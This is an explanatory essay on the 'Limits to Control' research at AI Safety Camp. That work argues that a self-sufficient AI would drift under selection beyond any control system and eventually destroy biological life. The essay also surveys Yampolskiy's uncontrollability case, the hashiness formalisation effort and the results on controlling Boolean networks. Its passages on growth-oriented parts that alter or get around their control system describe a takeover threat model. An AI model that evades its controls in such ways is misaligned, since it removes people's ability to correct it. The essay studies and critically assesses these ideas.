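# The "Limits to Control" project at AI Safety Camp and its argument that AGI cannot be controlled

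## The project, its people and what it produced

"Limits to Control" is a small line of research in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from harming people. Its researchers argue that no method could keep a self-sufficient AI safe for humans over the long term. Most of their writing is on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. They did part of the work through AI Safety Camp, an online programme that brings people new to the field into research teams.

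The project's members argue that an AI that could maintain and extend itself without people would gradually change, under strong evolutionary pressure, in ways that favor its own expansion. Over the long term, they claim, those changes would make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, and no design could prevent this. If no safe version can exist, they conclude, the only protection is not to build such a system. The theory is called substrate needs convergence, and *Substrate Needs Convergence* is also the title of a sequence of posts about it by Will Petillo, who wrote most of the introductory accounts. The "substrate" is the artificial hardware, and its "needs" are the conditions under which that hardware lasts and spreads.

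### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Remmelt Ellen, the argument's main advocate, uses a more physical definition. In *Limits to Control*, the description of a LessWrong tag, Ellen (2025) defines a "fully autonomous AI" as any assembly of artificial components that keeps learning new functions from its environment, and so maintains and adapts those components, without needing humans or other organic life. A language model running on chips that people manufacture, in buildings that people repair, does not meet this definition, however well it reasons. The argument is about what would happen once AI no longer depended on people in this way.

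Ellen distinguished narrow from general AI differently in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, an earlier version of the same description. There, a narrow AI acts in a single domain, cannot rewrite its own base code and has aims that its builders fully define. A general AI acts in several domains and can modify itself, and Ellen infers from this that nobody can determine whether the builders alone set all of its aims. Petillo writes mostly about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he defines as an AI able to maintain itself and shape the course of world events.

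Alignment means building an AI whose goals are compatible with what humans want. In these writings, control is the broader concept. In theory, system A controls system B if A can influence B to reach the states that A wants. In practice, according to Ellen, controlling an AGI requires a mechanism that detects and models the AI's effects, compares them with a reference and then corrects them. Either people or the AI itself could make the corrections. An aligned AI that corrects its own side effects is therefore still exercising control, so the argument must cover that case too.

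Ellen counts an AGI as safe if the conditions its operation produces around the planet stay within the range that humans need to survive. A proof that AGI cannot meet even this low standard would be a drastic result, because it would rule out human survival and not just a good future. He defines "long term" as forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice, so the claim would hold even if an AGI did no harm for centuries and then failed. The definitions alone therefore do not support a claim about the next few decades, though a reader may easily take "cannot be safe" that way.

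Ellen's research programme builds on these definitions. He first wants to find fundamental limits to control, meaning bounds that physics or information signalling imposes and that no amount of effort can remove. He then wants to describe processes by which an AI's learning components would drift into unsafe conditions beyond at least one of these limits. If he could establish both, the drift would contradict long-term safety, giving an impossibility theorem.

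### AI Safety Camp and its two streams

AI Safety Camp is a part-time programme in which teams work on selected projects for about three months. The programme page for the *11th edition* lists a commitment of 10 hours a week plus a weekly meeting. Anyone can propose a project, and the person who proposed it leads the team. The organisers comment on the plan and help to recruit. Linda Linsefors, who has a doctorate in physics, initiated the first camp, which took place in 2018. By December 2023, when the organisers appealed for money to continue, they counted eight editions, 74 teams and 251 participants.

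The camp's organisers ask for a plausible theory of change under some reasonable assumptions, and they accept projects whose assumptions contradict one another. Their site describes opinions ranging from aligning an AI is "not too hard" to it is "literally impossible". Hosting work on control limits therefore shows that the organisers found the plan coherent, but it doesn't mean they endorse the argument, and it is very little evidence about whether the argument is right.

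By 2024 the camp ran two streams, because Ellen and Linsefors disagreed about whether alignment is possible. Linsefors explained the arrangement in a comment under Ellen's post *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024). Ellen believed there was no way to make AGI safe, so he was interested only in projects that aim to stop AI progress. Linsefors thought alignment was probably technically possible, though she was not sure, and that the world needed more time to achieve it, so she was glad to have his projects alongside hers. Each of them could accept proposals independently, and most of the projects were in Linsefors's stream. She also wrote that Ellen's reasons were complicated and that she was still trying to understand them herself.

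Edition 9 ran from January to April 2024. It was the largest camp up to then, with 159 participants, and Linsefors and Ellen ran it by themselves. Nicky Pochinkov's *AISC 2024* (2023) summarises all 29 projects on offer. Four of them stood under the heading "To not build uncontrollable AI", which was Ellen's stream:

- a specification of permitted uses for products built on large AI models
- a news website for critics of AI
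- legal action against the use of copyrighted data in training
- a study of whether campaigns of messages to the US Congress work

None of the four examined the argument that AGI is uncontrollable. The stream existed because of Ellen's belief, but that year it focused on restricting AI companies, and people who did not share the belief could join.

### The people

Forrest Landry originated the argument. AI Safety Camp's project list for edition 10 introduced him as a polymath funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on large-scale risks. Landry had already set out his reasoning formally, but in a mix of computer programs and a precise analytical language. Ellen admits that the reasoning is inaccessible to other researchers in that form.

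Much of Ellen's own contribution has therefore been explaining Landry's arguments. In a comment under his essay *The Control Problem* (2023), Ellen mentions ten or more attempts to summarise them. He is also a campaigner and works with groups, including artists and environmentalists, that want to end the scaling-up of AI.

Petillo (2024) is more detached, and in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* declines to say whether he thinks the argument is true. He reports that he became less sceptical as he came to understand it, and that he had at first misunderstood its core claim. Ellen helped edit the post so that it would represent the theory accurately, at least to a first approximation. The post is therefore a fair guide to what the theory's supporters claim, but not independent support for the theory.

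Anders Sandberg, who had written with Landry before, is the research collaborator. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (Ellen, 2024) describes five conversations in which Landry explained his reasoning to Sandberg and reduced it to a simple model. Explaining the model took eight hours. Sandberg then began putting it into mathematical notation. He seems not to have fully accepted the conclusion. For a 2025 workshop, he offered a talk on theoretical limits to control titled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" Roman Yampolskiy, a professor who has published several works on the uncontrollability of AI, also collaborated with Ellen on the subject, though his writings are a separate body of work.

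### Where the name comes from

AI Safety Camp listed no project called "Limits to Control" in edition 9 or edition 10. The nearest match is "Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability", number 7 of the 32 projects in edition 10, which ran from January to April 2025. Uncontainability is the narrower claim that no control mechanism can cover enough of an AGI's effects to guarantee safety, and "hashiness" measures how thoroughly a function in the toy model mixes its inputs. The camp's summary of the edition's results names Ellen as project lead, Landry as supervisor and Sandberg as research lead, with Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu as the other team members. The camp listed the project under "Evaluate risks from AI" rather than "Stop/Pause AI".

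The project is easily confused with one that Petillo led in the same edition on simulator theory, which treats a language model as a simulator rather than as a tool or an agent. None of his four teammates worked on hashiness.

The line of work at the camp is older than either project, and it looks very much like one continuing effort under successive titles. Edition 7 had a team called "AGI Inherent Non-Safety", and AI Safety Camp records two later grants to it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, of $170,000 and $135,000. In its fundraiser for edition 11, AI Safety Camp credits the same total, $305,000, to the project that Ellen leads with Sandberg "to formalize AGI uncontrollability". Ellen's 2024 proposal also mentions two grants from the fund.

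The present name dates from the spring of 2025. In April the LessWrong tag was still called "Fundamental Controllability Limits". The phrase "a new field: Limits to Control" appeared in the May announcement of the *Limits to Control Workshop* (2025), and the tag had the new name by 2 July, when Ellen last edited it. By then he had also softened his wording, from dynamics that are "impossible to control" to dynamics that "cannot be sufficiently controlled". The newer phrase is easier to defend because a control system can be useful and still fail to guarantee safety. "Limits to Control" is the name of the tag, the workshop and the proposed field, and only loosely describes the camp project.

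### The outputs, by date

Ten posts carry the tag, and Petillo wrote five of them. With the camp project and the workshop added, the main items are these:

- 2 June 2023: Ellen's essay *The Control Problem*, whose full title goes on to ask whether the problem is "Unsolved or Unsolvable?" It is the earliest post under the tag.
- 7 March 2024: Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that draws on Ellen's essay, on a podcast interview with him and on a conversation with Sandberg. Petillo recommends it as the starting point for his sequence.
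- 22 October 2024: Petillo's "Lenses of Control". He wrote this single post as a follow-up, having come to suspect that he and a critic disagreed about which kinds of failure matter.
- 9 November 2024: Ellen's proposal for the hashiness project, with a draft paper due by April 2025.
- 28 December 2024: Petillo's "The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian".
- January to April 2025: the hashiness team's work at edition 10.
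- 11 to 13 June 2025: the workshop, at the University of Louisville in Kentucky.
- 27 June 2025: Petillo's "Project Moonbeam".
- 11 July 2025: Ellen's "Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'", at 26 minutes' reading time the longest of the posts.
- 7 August 2025: Petillo's "Principles of AI Uncontrollability".

Most of this explains an argument that Landry had already worked out, or responds to people who had misunderstood or doubted it. The exception is the hashiness project, which aimed to produce a new result. Ellen acknowledged in his proposal that nobody had yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation that proves uncontainability from sound premises. After the camp, the team called its work a "first, exploratory step".

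The workshop has produced little public material. Orpheus Lummis organised it with Ellen and Veron, and Lummis's organisation, HΩ, hosted it. In its notice, *Limits to Control Workshop*, HΩ promised to add summaries and key insights afterwards and listed a paper by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron as forthcoming. In November 2026, the section of the LessWrong announcement meant for the proceedings still contained only that promise.

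### Edition 11 and 2026

Edition 11 of the camp ran from January to April 2026. Robert Kralisch coordinated technical research, and Linsefors stepped back to an advisory role. The edition had no project on hashiness and none called "Limits to Control". Ellen and Petillo were still at the camp but led other projects, according to the list that AI Safety Camp published for team applicants. Ellen was leading a writers' circle for critiques of AI companies that skip over safety failures, and Petillo was leading a project to model how countries might reach a treaty to pause AI development.

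The argument is a premise of a third project on that list. Stop AI, a nonviolent activist group that demands a permanent global ban on superintelligence, was recruiting local organisers. In its pitch, the group said that, according to research, sufficient control of ASI is outside theoretical limits, and that "perpetual control is as impossible as perpetual motion". The impossibility of perpetual motion follows from well-tested laws of physics, whereas Ellen's team had set out a year earlier to find a corresponding theorem for AGI.

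## The argument that even an aligned superintelligence would become lethal

The argument starts from a situation that most alignment researchers would call a success. Developers have built an ASI, its goals are compatible with what people want, and nobody has misused it. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo observes that alignment researchers tend to stop worrying at this point because they assume that a sufficiently powerful agent gets what it intends. The standard view has four requirements. Developers need a reliable way to give an AI goals and a way to pick goals they would accept, the goals have to suit humanity as a whole, and unsafe systems built by reckless people must not displace the safe ones. Substrate-needs convergence adds a fifth requirement, that a system which starts out safe stays safe at scale and over the long term, and according to the theory there is no chance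 of meeting it.

### A population of parts

The theory's supporters picture an ASI as a population of components, such as chips, robots, factories and programs, rather than a single mind. The boundaries between these components are looser than those between people. Ellen gives the physical reason for this picture in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, a short statement of the theory: every component wears out, so a self-sufficient AGI has to make its own replacements. That takes mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly plants, which the AGI's existing parts would have to run. The population keeps changing as the AGI produces new hardware and copies newly learned code onto it.

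The supporters mean "evolution" literally, because selection can act on any population whose members vary in ways that affect how long they last or how often they multiply. Petillo adds that the argument does not depend on whether there is one AI or several, how fast it arose, or how strict its internal hierarchy is.

He breaks the argument into nine steps:

1. No system, however intelligent, can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on the world around it.
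2. Machinery that modifies itself, through repair, upgrades or replication, has effects that even the ASI cannot foresee.
3. As a result, some newly learned or assembled parts end up acting in more growth-oriented ways than the ASI intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. Protecting the original goals against this selection takes more control than any system can have.
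6. Over time, the parts and goals that best meet the parts' own needs replace the others.
7. Silicon machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The ASI therefore expands and eventually destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever values its builders gave it.

### What an ASI cannot foresee (steps 1 and 2)

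In his 2023 essay *The Control Problem*, Ellen finds limits at every stage of control, from detecting an AI's effects to correcting them. Sensors pick up a small, noisy part of what happens, models leave out detail, and corrections arrive after a delay. An AGI could not fully model even itself, because some of its future code will depend on inputs it has not yet received. Ellen presents many of these limits as questions for academics to work on, so the essay is closer to a research agenda than a set of derived bounds.

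In the discussion under the essay, he adds that tracking the side effects of one piece of code takes many other pieces of code, which have side effects of their own to track.

Landry relies on Rice's theorem, a result from computer science which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. In a 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*), he gives the example of a message from an alien civilisation, which no general procedure could establish as safe or unsafe to read. He infers that no general procedure could establish whether an AI is safe either. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still verify particular ones. Roman Yen concedes this in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, his summary of Landry's dialogue "No People as Pets",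 but argues that nobody could restrict a self-modifying AGI to writing programs that people know how to check.

These two steps are the least controversial. Petillo describes them as the law of unintended consequences applied to a very capable agent. They establish that there will be errors, but not how large they will be.

### How growth comes to be favoured (steps 3 and 4)

Evolution here covers more than random mutation. The nearest equivalent to a mutation in DNA is a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a computer's memory. But an AGI's parts would also vary as they learn code from their inputs, as the machinery assembles hardware in new configurations, and as existing parts connect to the system in new ways. Ellen emphasizes the last of these because a function that already works can take on a new role without evolving from scratch.

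Most variants would gain nothing and disappear, and the ASI would suppress others. Petillo's argument requires only that some survive, and he compares these to cancer. The immune system destroys most cells that turn cancerous, but some resist and kill the body. An ASI might suppress variants better than an immune system suppresses cancer because it is intelligent. It might also do worse, because it is larger and more complex and because its growth-oriented parts could help the whole system survive. Petillo leaves this open because it affects how likely the outcome is, and he is arguing only that the outcome is plausible.

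Both he and Ellen also use the example of toxoplasma, a single-celled parasite that changes an infected rat's brain so that the rat no longer fears the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite moves to its next host. A tiny piece of genetic code has redirected a much more capable animal. Ellen then points out a flaw in the comparison that makes his conclusion more pessimistic. A growth-oriented variant inside an AGI need not harm the AGI, and may well help it. The correction system that people built in for their own protection holds back the AGI's growth. Selection maintains the human immune system because it helps humans survive and reproduce, but Ellen expects selection to remove the AGI's correction system because it limits the AGI's growth.

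The argument does not require any part to want to grow. Landry gives the example of the first living cells, which had no intention of reproducing. Many of them probably could not reproduce, and those died out. Rutt, the interviewer, restated the idea by saying that if there are 10,000 early AGIs in 2050 and only a few tend to expand, those few will dominate by 2100. Landry agreed with this summary. According to Petillo, a part wholly devoted to growth also has an advantage over one only partly devoted to it.

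### The control needed and the control possible (step 5)

Step 5 is the claim that an ASI could not catch its deviant parts in time. Someone could accept the earlier steps and still reject this one, and Petillo regards it as the most significant point of disagreement.

His case for it is about prediction. Atoms in a container of gas move chaotically, yet a simple law predicts the pressure because their movements average out. Three bodies orbiting one another in space are easy to simulate, but any error in their measured starting positions grows exponentially, so the simulated paths soon diverge from the real ones. If an initial error ε grows as ε·e^(λt), it reaches a tolerable limit Δ after a time of (1/λ)·ln(Δ/ε). Measuring ten times more precisely therefore adds only a fixed amount of time before the prediction fails. Step 5 is much more plausible if the world responds to an ASI's actions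 like the three bodies than like the gas.

In a later post, "The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian", Petillo compares a self-sufficient AGI to the psychohistorian of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, who can predict the course of civilisation in aggregate, as one can predict the behaviour of a gas. Petillo thinks that such an AGI would also have superb models but only be able to nudge events, and that in the real world, unlike in the novels, the chaos would not average out. Some people instead picture AGI as a clever robot that could simply leave for space, and others as a puppet-master in command of a loyal infrastructure.

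*Lenses of Control* (2024) tries to explain why sceptics expect an ASI's errors to stay small. It suggests they are thinking of what it calls wide-to-narrow control, in which a designer understands a domain, picks a goal within it and builds a system that falls slightly short. Its own concern is narrow-to-wide control, in which the designer sees only a slice of reality and builds something whose effects spread far beyond that slice. Some of those effects change what the designer goes on to build. Jet engineers, for example, have been very good at preventing crashes but have put much less effort into controlling how jets affect society, and some of those effects, such as military uses, probably steered later designs. A more dramatic example is the plough, which produced food surpluses. These contributed to dense populations, powerful elites and large-scale warfare, which in turn created demand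 for more technology.

On this view, aviation's low failure rate measures a different kind of error, so it is not evidence against step 5. Petillo accepts that an ASI would foresee the wider consequences of its actions better than any human, but argues that to predict a new technology's effects on the world, it would have to model the whole world, including itself.

The same post considers an ASI that notices its mistakes and keeps correcting them. Petillo argues that selection pulls such a system away from good outcomes more strongly than correction pulls it toward them. Selection acts on every part all the time and exploits any flaw, while the control system has to suppress every dangerous variant without fail. An AGI gives selection many flaws to exploit, because its many parts learn different things in unfamiliar environments and affect one another. The most dangerous variants are those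 that can alter the control system. Ellen adds that error correction removes only the harmful variants it can detect, leaving the undetectable ones to spread.

In one of the comments on his LessWrong page, *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*, Petillo compresses the dilemma into a formula:

y = x^a − x^b

Here y is the AI's impact on the world (positive values are good) and x is its capability. The exponent a is the rate at which the power of the control system grows with capability, and b is the rate at which the area it has to control grows. If a is 1 and b is 2, a capability of 10 gives an impact of −90 and a capability of 100 gives −9,900, so a smarter AI makes things worse. If a is larger than b, a smarter AI makes things better. The formula clarifies that the disagreement is about which exponent is larger, but it does not resolve it.

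### From lost goals to a dead planet (steps 6 to 9)

If control falls short, the original goals erode. Petillo expects growth-oriented goals to be added on top of the old ones at first, and full replacement to become more likely over time.

Petillo treats the incompatibility between the growth of machines and living things as fairly obvious, pointing to the deadly temperatures and chemicals of chip-making and to the damage industry has already done to the environment. Landry's argument, as Yen summarises it, is based on chemistry. Carbon compounds generally react between about −100 and 500 degrees Celsius and silica compounds between about 500 and 3,000, so making and remaking silicon hardware takes far more energy than living tissue can withstand. Living things also need oxygen and water, which rust machines. Landry notes in the interview that chip factories already keep people out of their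 clean rooms as far as possible, because dust and moisture ruin the product.

Ellen worries about the countless conditions, subtler than temperature and pressure, that an AGI's parts would need and that selection would bring about without the AGI's controls being able to track them. The AGI could presumably measure temperature and pressure and hold them at levels that suit humans, but he calls this reassurance misleading.

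Yen thinks changing the material would not solve the problem. Chips made of carbon nanotubes might be less toxic, but the machines would still compete with living things for space and atoms, and might reduce the oxygen and water around them to protect their parts. Humans outcompeted chimpanzees even though the two share most of their biology. In a comment under Yen's summary, Landry proposes a more general rule. Agents need energy to act, so those that get and use it in the same way will tend to become aligned over time, while those that do so differently will drift apart.

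As for competitive advantage, no living thing eats silicon machines or can break them down, so they would enter the ecosystem as a species without natural enemies. Ellen estimates that they could reproduce their hardware in days to months, whereas humans take decades to reproduce. Landry concludes that living things could survive only behind a barrier, and that a single gap in it at any time would be fatal. The machines would have to maintain the barrier, because only they could build one strong enough. He also argues that people would have nothing to offer in exchange, because machines would surpass them in physical labour and intelligence and would have no use for human reproduction. An aligned AGI might maintain the barrier without getting anything in return. Yen replies that an AGI which continually rewrites its own code would eventually overwrite or get around any instruction to do so.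 This part of the argument therefore also depends on step 5.

One objection is that the same reasoning would prove that humanity must destroy itself even without AI, since people cannot foresee all the effects of their actions either, and competition rewards those who grow at others' expense. Petillo answers that humans depend on the biosphere, so they suffer when they damage it, and this pulls them back, however imperfectly, towards living within its limits. Machines on a different substrate would lack that restraint. He also considers whether an ASI might spare the last pockets of life because it would gain little by expanding into them. He thinks sceptics must explain why every growing part of the ASI would leave those places alone indefinitely.

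Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across whole ecosystems. Ellen, who reports the figure, argues that evolution would run much faster in machines than it did in early life, because machines would start with working functions instead of from nothing, and standardised hardware lets code spread almost without moving matter. He does not give a calculation. His 2023 essay puts the relevant period at decades to centuries, shorter than the thousand years or more he uses elsewhere.

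### How this differs from instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is a much better-known argument for expecting powerful AI to be dangerous. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it survives and has resources, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek both. For example, an AGI might build more computers to simulate its plans more accurately.

In that example the AGI plans to get the computers as a means to an end, but substrate-needs convergence requires no such plan. Ellen contrasts internal optimisation for explicit goals with external selection for implicit needs. Parts whose side effects help them last and multiply become more common, whether or not anything in the system represents this as a goal. Petillo describes the theory as an extension of instrumental convergence, in which the implicit value placed on growth eventually overrides the AI's explicit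 values. Ellen calls the two theories complementary, which I think fits the mechanism better, since selection would operate even if the ASI did not have power as a goal.

Giving an agent the right goals removes the danger that comes from its plans, but it protects against the danger from selection among its parts only for as long as the agent can enforce those goals.

It also means that the process can start without a superintelligence. Landry told Rutt that the machines could be a tenth as smart as people. In his account, commercial and military competition leads people to hand over one task after another, across two or three generations, until the machines can maintain and reproduce themselves. People could try to block the feedback, but he expects leaks to appear and their effects to add up. A sudden leap in intelligence would only speed up the process.

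### How strong the claims are

Landry says in the interview that the outcome is certain, not merely a risk. Ellen writes that AGI would "necessarily converge" on human extinction.

In his 2023 essay, Ellen separates uncontainability from a stronger claim, convergence. If AGI is uncontainable, nobody can guarantee that the probability of it killing everyone stays below some acceptable limit. An AGI could be uncontainable and still never harm anyone. Convergence is the prediction that the probability of AGI killing everyone approaches 1 over time, and it depends on all nine steps of the argument. Ellen considers uncontainability alone enough reason never to come close to building AGI.

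Petillo claims much less. He aims only to show that the argument is plausible, and says that proving step 5 is beyond the scope of his post. When a reader asked in the comments for a link to the proof, Ellen warned that his answer would be unsatisfying. He wrote that there was no point in moving on to the formal reasoning until people grasped the overall shape of the argument. He did say that the reasoning must compare the range of effects that selection can act on with the range that a control system can detect, model, simulate, evaluate and correct. The hashiness model is an attempt to express part of this mathematically.

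### Yampolskiy's separate case

Roman Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to evolution or the needs of silicon hardware. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he notes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in solving it, and that he knows of no proof or rigorous argument that AI control is solvable even in principle. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and assumes for simplicity that there is only one. He thinks several would be harder to make safe, so a negative result for one is enough.

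*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs, premise by premise, the version of Yampolskiy's argument that he gave in a podcast interview. Keeping a superintelligence safe permanently would mean writing the most complex software ever made, without any bugs, and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more while it modifies itself and hostile people interfere with it. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it. A self-modifying system can also store parts of its code outside itself, where guarantees about the original program don't apply. And after an existential catastrophe there is no second attempt. Yampolskiy calls the goal a perpetual safety machine, by analogy with a perpetual motion machine.

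These premises imply that nobody can guarantee safety, which is close to Ellen's uncontainability, but they do not imply that disaster is certain. Yampolskiy calls the best available result "Safer AI", though he adds that this is not good enough when humanity's existence is at stake. The abstract of the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise refers to arguments and evidence that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled".

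Yampolskiy also sets a higher standard for success than Ellen does. He asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. A benevolent ASI that ran the world and kept everyone alive would not meet his standard, but it would meet Ellen's, which requires only that conditions stay survivable.

Petillo brought the two lines of thought together in August 2025 in "Principles of AI Uncontrollability", which takes Yampolskiy's book as its starting point. He imagines all possible AI designs at each level of capability. At low levels, most designs that do not help people are harmless, because they break or nobody buys them. As capability rises, similar flaws become destructive, and the beneficial designs form a narrow band within a much larger dangerous region. An AI can end up outside the band because its developers design it badly, because malicious people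 build it to do harm, or because a good system drifts out later. He thinks most safety research deals with bad design. Substrate-needs convergence is a theory about drift, so it would still apply if researchers solved the design problem and governments stopped the malicious people.

This post is more cautious than the theory it supports. Petillo distinguishes "I don't see a way to do this" from an inescapable contradiction, and says that the field's slow progress on safety does not prove a contradiction. He also lists ways drift might not happen. Some AIs may lack the combination of properties that causes it, and others might restrain themselves permanently, provided that the restraining system does not drift too. He ends by proposing that people ask which AIs can be made safely, rather than how to make AI safely.

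## The attempt to put the argument into mathematics

Step 5 of the argument, the claim that an ASI could not catch its deviant parts in time, compares the control an ASI would need with the control it could have. Ellen and his collaborators hoped to turn this comparison into a theorem. In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, he conceded that no such theorem existed in mathematical notation, and that other researchers could not use Landry's formalisation. A standard proof would let people who had never spoken to Landry check the logic. Ellen added that the team would also have to explain how the premises correspond to the physical world, since otherwise readers would not know what the proof was about.

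Ellen expected the argument to be hard to formalise, and compared the task with three famous impossibility results. Gödel had to invent a new formal language for his incompleteness theorems. Computer scientists argued for years over the CAP theorem, which limits what a distributed database can guarantee, and physicists spent decades testing Bell's theorem about quantum mechanics. The comparison explains why a correct argument might meet resistance, but in all three cases sceptics had a published proof to examine. Ellen had to ask applicants not to look for flaws until they understood the model, and admitted he could not give them good evidence beforehand that it was worth their time.

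### The hashiness model

The model came out of Landry's conversations with Sandberg. In the second, they set out a control theory of AGI. In the fourth, they described how inputs and outputs pass between the control system, the AGI and the human environment, and in the fifth they arrived at the concept of hashiness. In Sandberg's words, the thesis is that no control mechanism can "guarantee aligned behavior", and that control takes more resources and forcing ability as the target behaviour becomes more complex and abstract, until the requirement becomes unattainable. He wanted a toy model in which mathematicians could analyse this rigorously.

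In the toy model, binary functions, which turn a string of 0s and 1s into an output of 0s and 1s, stand in for the AGI and for the alignment system meant to steer it. Sandberg proposed grading these functions by their circuit complexity and their "hashiness". Circuit complexity is the number of elementary logic gates in the smallest circuit that computes the function. Hashiness is how much the function mixes information, and is named after hash functions, which cryptographers design so that changing one input bit scrambles the whole output. The mathematical problem is to find the limits on predicates (yes-or-no conditions) under which the alignment system would keep making the AGI stand-in produce a desired output.

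Ellen expects the model to show that selection can act on a wider range of effects than any control system can correct, and that the gap grows over time. He reasons that more intelligence requires more components, and that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. But this makes control harder only if the controller has to track most of the interactions, which depends on the function.

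### An illustration with ten inputs

Functions can differ greatly in how far some of their inputs determine the output, as a small example from outside the project shows. Suppose a function has ten inputs, each 0 or 1. The AND function gives 1 only if all ten inputs are 1, so setting any one input to 0 fixes the output at 0. The parity function gives 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. Knowing nine of the inputs isn't enough to predict its output, because the tenth can flip it. Either function can be built from nine two-input gates, so circuit complexity barely distinguishes them, but parity mixes its inputs far more.

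Now suppose that a controller sets some of the inputs in advance and the others are random. Its chance of getting the output it wants is:

| Inputs the controller sets | AND, aiming for 0 | AND, aiming for 1 | Parity, aiming for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 9 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The difficulty of control depends on the target as well as the function. With ten inputs, AND is easy to hold at 0 but hard to hold at 1, because only one of the 1,024 possible input strings gives 1. The difficulty also depends on what the controller can see. A controller that can read nine inputs before choosing the tenth can always set the parity. A cryptographic hash function is much harder to steer, even for a controller that sees everything. The best known general method is trial and error, which takes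 about a thousand attempts to get ten chosen output bits and about a million to get twenty.

### What the team planned and what it reported

Ellen planned to have at least one paper drafted by April 2025. It would explain the premises, formalise the hashiness model and present a proof by contradiction, if there was one. It would state how far the result extended, for instance to a control system built into the AGI. The team would first write out the reasoning in prose, then work through the mathematics with Sandberg at a whiteboard in Oxford or Stockholm, and submit the paper to a journal. A second stage would extend the model from uncontainability to convergence on extinction.

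AI Safety Camp's summary of the results describes a more modest project, in which the team was exploring which parameters matter when someone tries to control an agent and how fast the required resources grow with them. The growth might be linear, exponential or marked by abrupt phase transitions, as with parity in the table, where setting inputs achieves nothing until the last one is set. The summary gives no answer and mentions neither a theorem nor the second stage.

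This was a large retreat from the plan, but the new question has the advantage that its answer could count against the thesis. If the resources needed for control grew only linearly, a more capable AI could plausibly supply them. Exponential growth would support Ellen's view that the gap widens.

The team's next public event was the workshop in Louisville in June 2025. *Limits to Control Workshop* treats the idea that people can keep enough control over increasingly autonomous AI as a hypothesis that needs serious investigation, which is a more open starting point than in Ellen's writing. Besides Sandberg's talk, the programme included a session by Veron on a framework and "engineered toy models" of control dynamics, probably the session closest to the camp project. Landry was to lead a whiteboard discussion of virtual machines in recursive feedback, Richard Everheart to present a logical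 framework for alignment, and Petillo to discuss how to communicate about AI safety.

One reader asked whether the workshop would cover an AI's motivation to accept human control. An organiser replied that the planned talks were more about the environment in which an agent evolves than about the agent itself, though the subject might come up in discussion. The organiser added that they would not feel safe if control depended on the agent's cooperation.

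The workshop's reading list also included a planned paper by Everheart on his framework. As of December 2026, searches by author and topic had not found the forthcoming paper by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron, though it may still be in preparation. Until it appears, outsiders have Sandberg's one-paragraph description of the hashiness model, transcripts of the conversations behind it and a podcast explanation, but no definition of hashiness precise enough to calculate with.

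### What mathematicians know about controlling Boolean networks

An established body of mathematics, however, covers a closely related problem, the control of Boolean networks. A Boolean network is a set of nodes, each with the value 0 or 1. At every step, all the nodes update, each according to a fixed function of the nodes' current values. Biologists use such networks to model how genes switch each other on and off. A network is controllable if someone can drive it from any state to any other by acting on a chosen few nodes. None of the researchers below was responding to Landry or Ellen.

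The problem is very hard in general. Weiss, Margaliot and Even (2017), in *Minimal Controllability of Conjunctive Boolean Networks is NP-Complete*, report a result by Tatsuya Akutsu and colleagues that deciding whether any sequence of controls leads from one given state to another is NP-hard. Deciding whether a network is controllable is therefore NP-hard too, so no fast method works for every network unless a widely believed conjecture is false. *A P Systems Variant for Reasoning about Sequential Controllability of Boolean Networks* (2023) proves that a version in which the controls change in sequence is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. This version is that hard even for networks with no controls, because predicting whether a network will ever reach a given state is already PSPACE-complete. This supports Petillo's emphasis on prediction as the bottleneck.

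But these results are about the worst case. Some kinds of network can be much easier, and heavy mixing sometimes even helps. Networks that use only parity functions are linear, so ordinary algebra applies to them. *On the Number of Control Nodes of Threshold and XOR Boolean Networks* (Fok, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives fast algorithms for testing whether such networks are controllable and for computing the control signals. *On the Minimal Controllability of Boolean Networks With k-Regular Dependency Graphs* (Fok, Wong and Ching, 2026) proves that for every odd n from 3 up, there is a network of n nodes in which each node takes the parity of n − 1 nodes and a single control node steers the whole network.

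Their construction is small enough to check by hand when n is 3. Writing ⊕ for the parity of two values, the update rules are:

x₁ → x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂ → x₂ ⊕ x₃, x₃ → x₁ ⊕ x₃

After each update, the controller can flip x₁ but no other node. To get from 000 to 011, it flips x₁ in the first two steps but not the third, and the network passes through 100 and 001 on the way. Each flip spreads to the other nodes in a predictable pattern, so the controller can combine flips to reach any of the eight states.

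AND functions are easy to fix at 0, but they can make a network harder to control. If all the nodes in a loop of AND functions are 0, they stay at 0 unless an outside control replaces one of the loop's rules. Weiss and his co-authors found a fast test for whether a given set of controls is enough in such a network, but proved that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard. A useful definition of hashiness therefore has to capture more than how many inputs affect each output. It would have to distinguish parity, whose mixing a controller can exploit, from cryptographic hashing.

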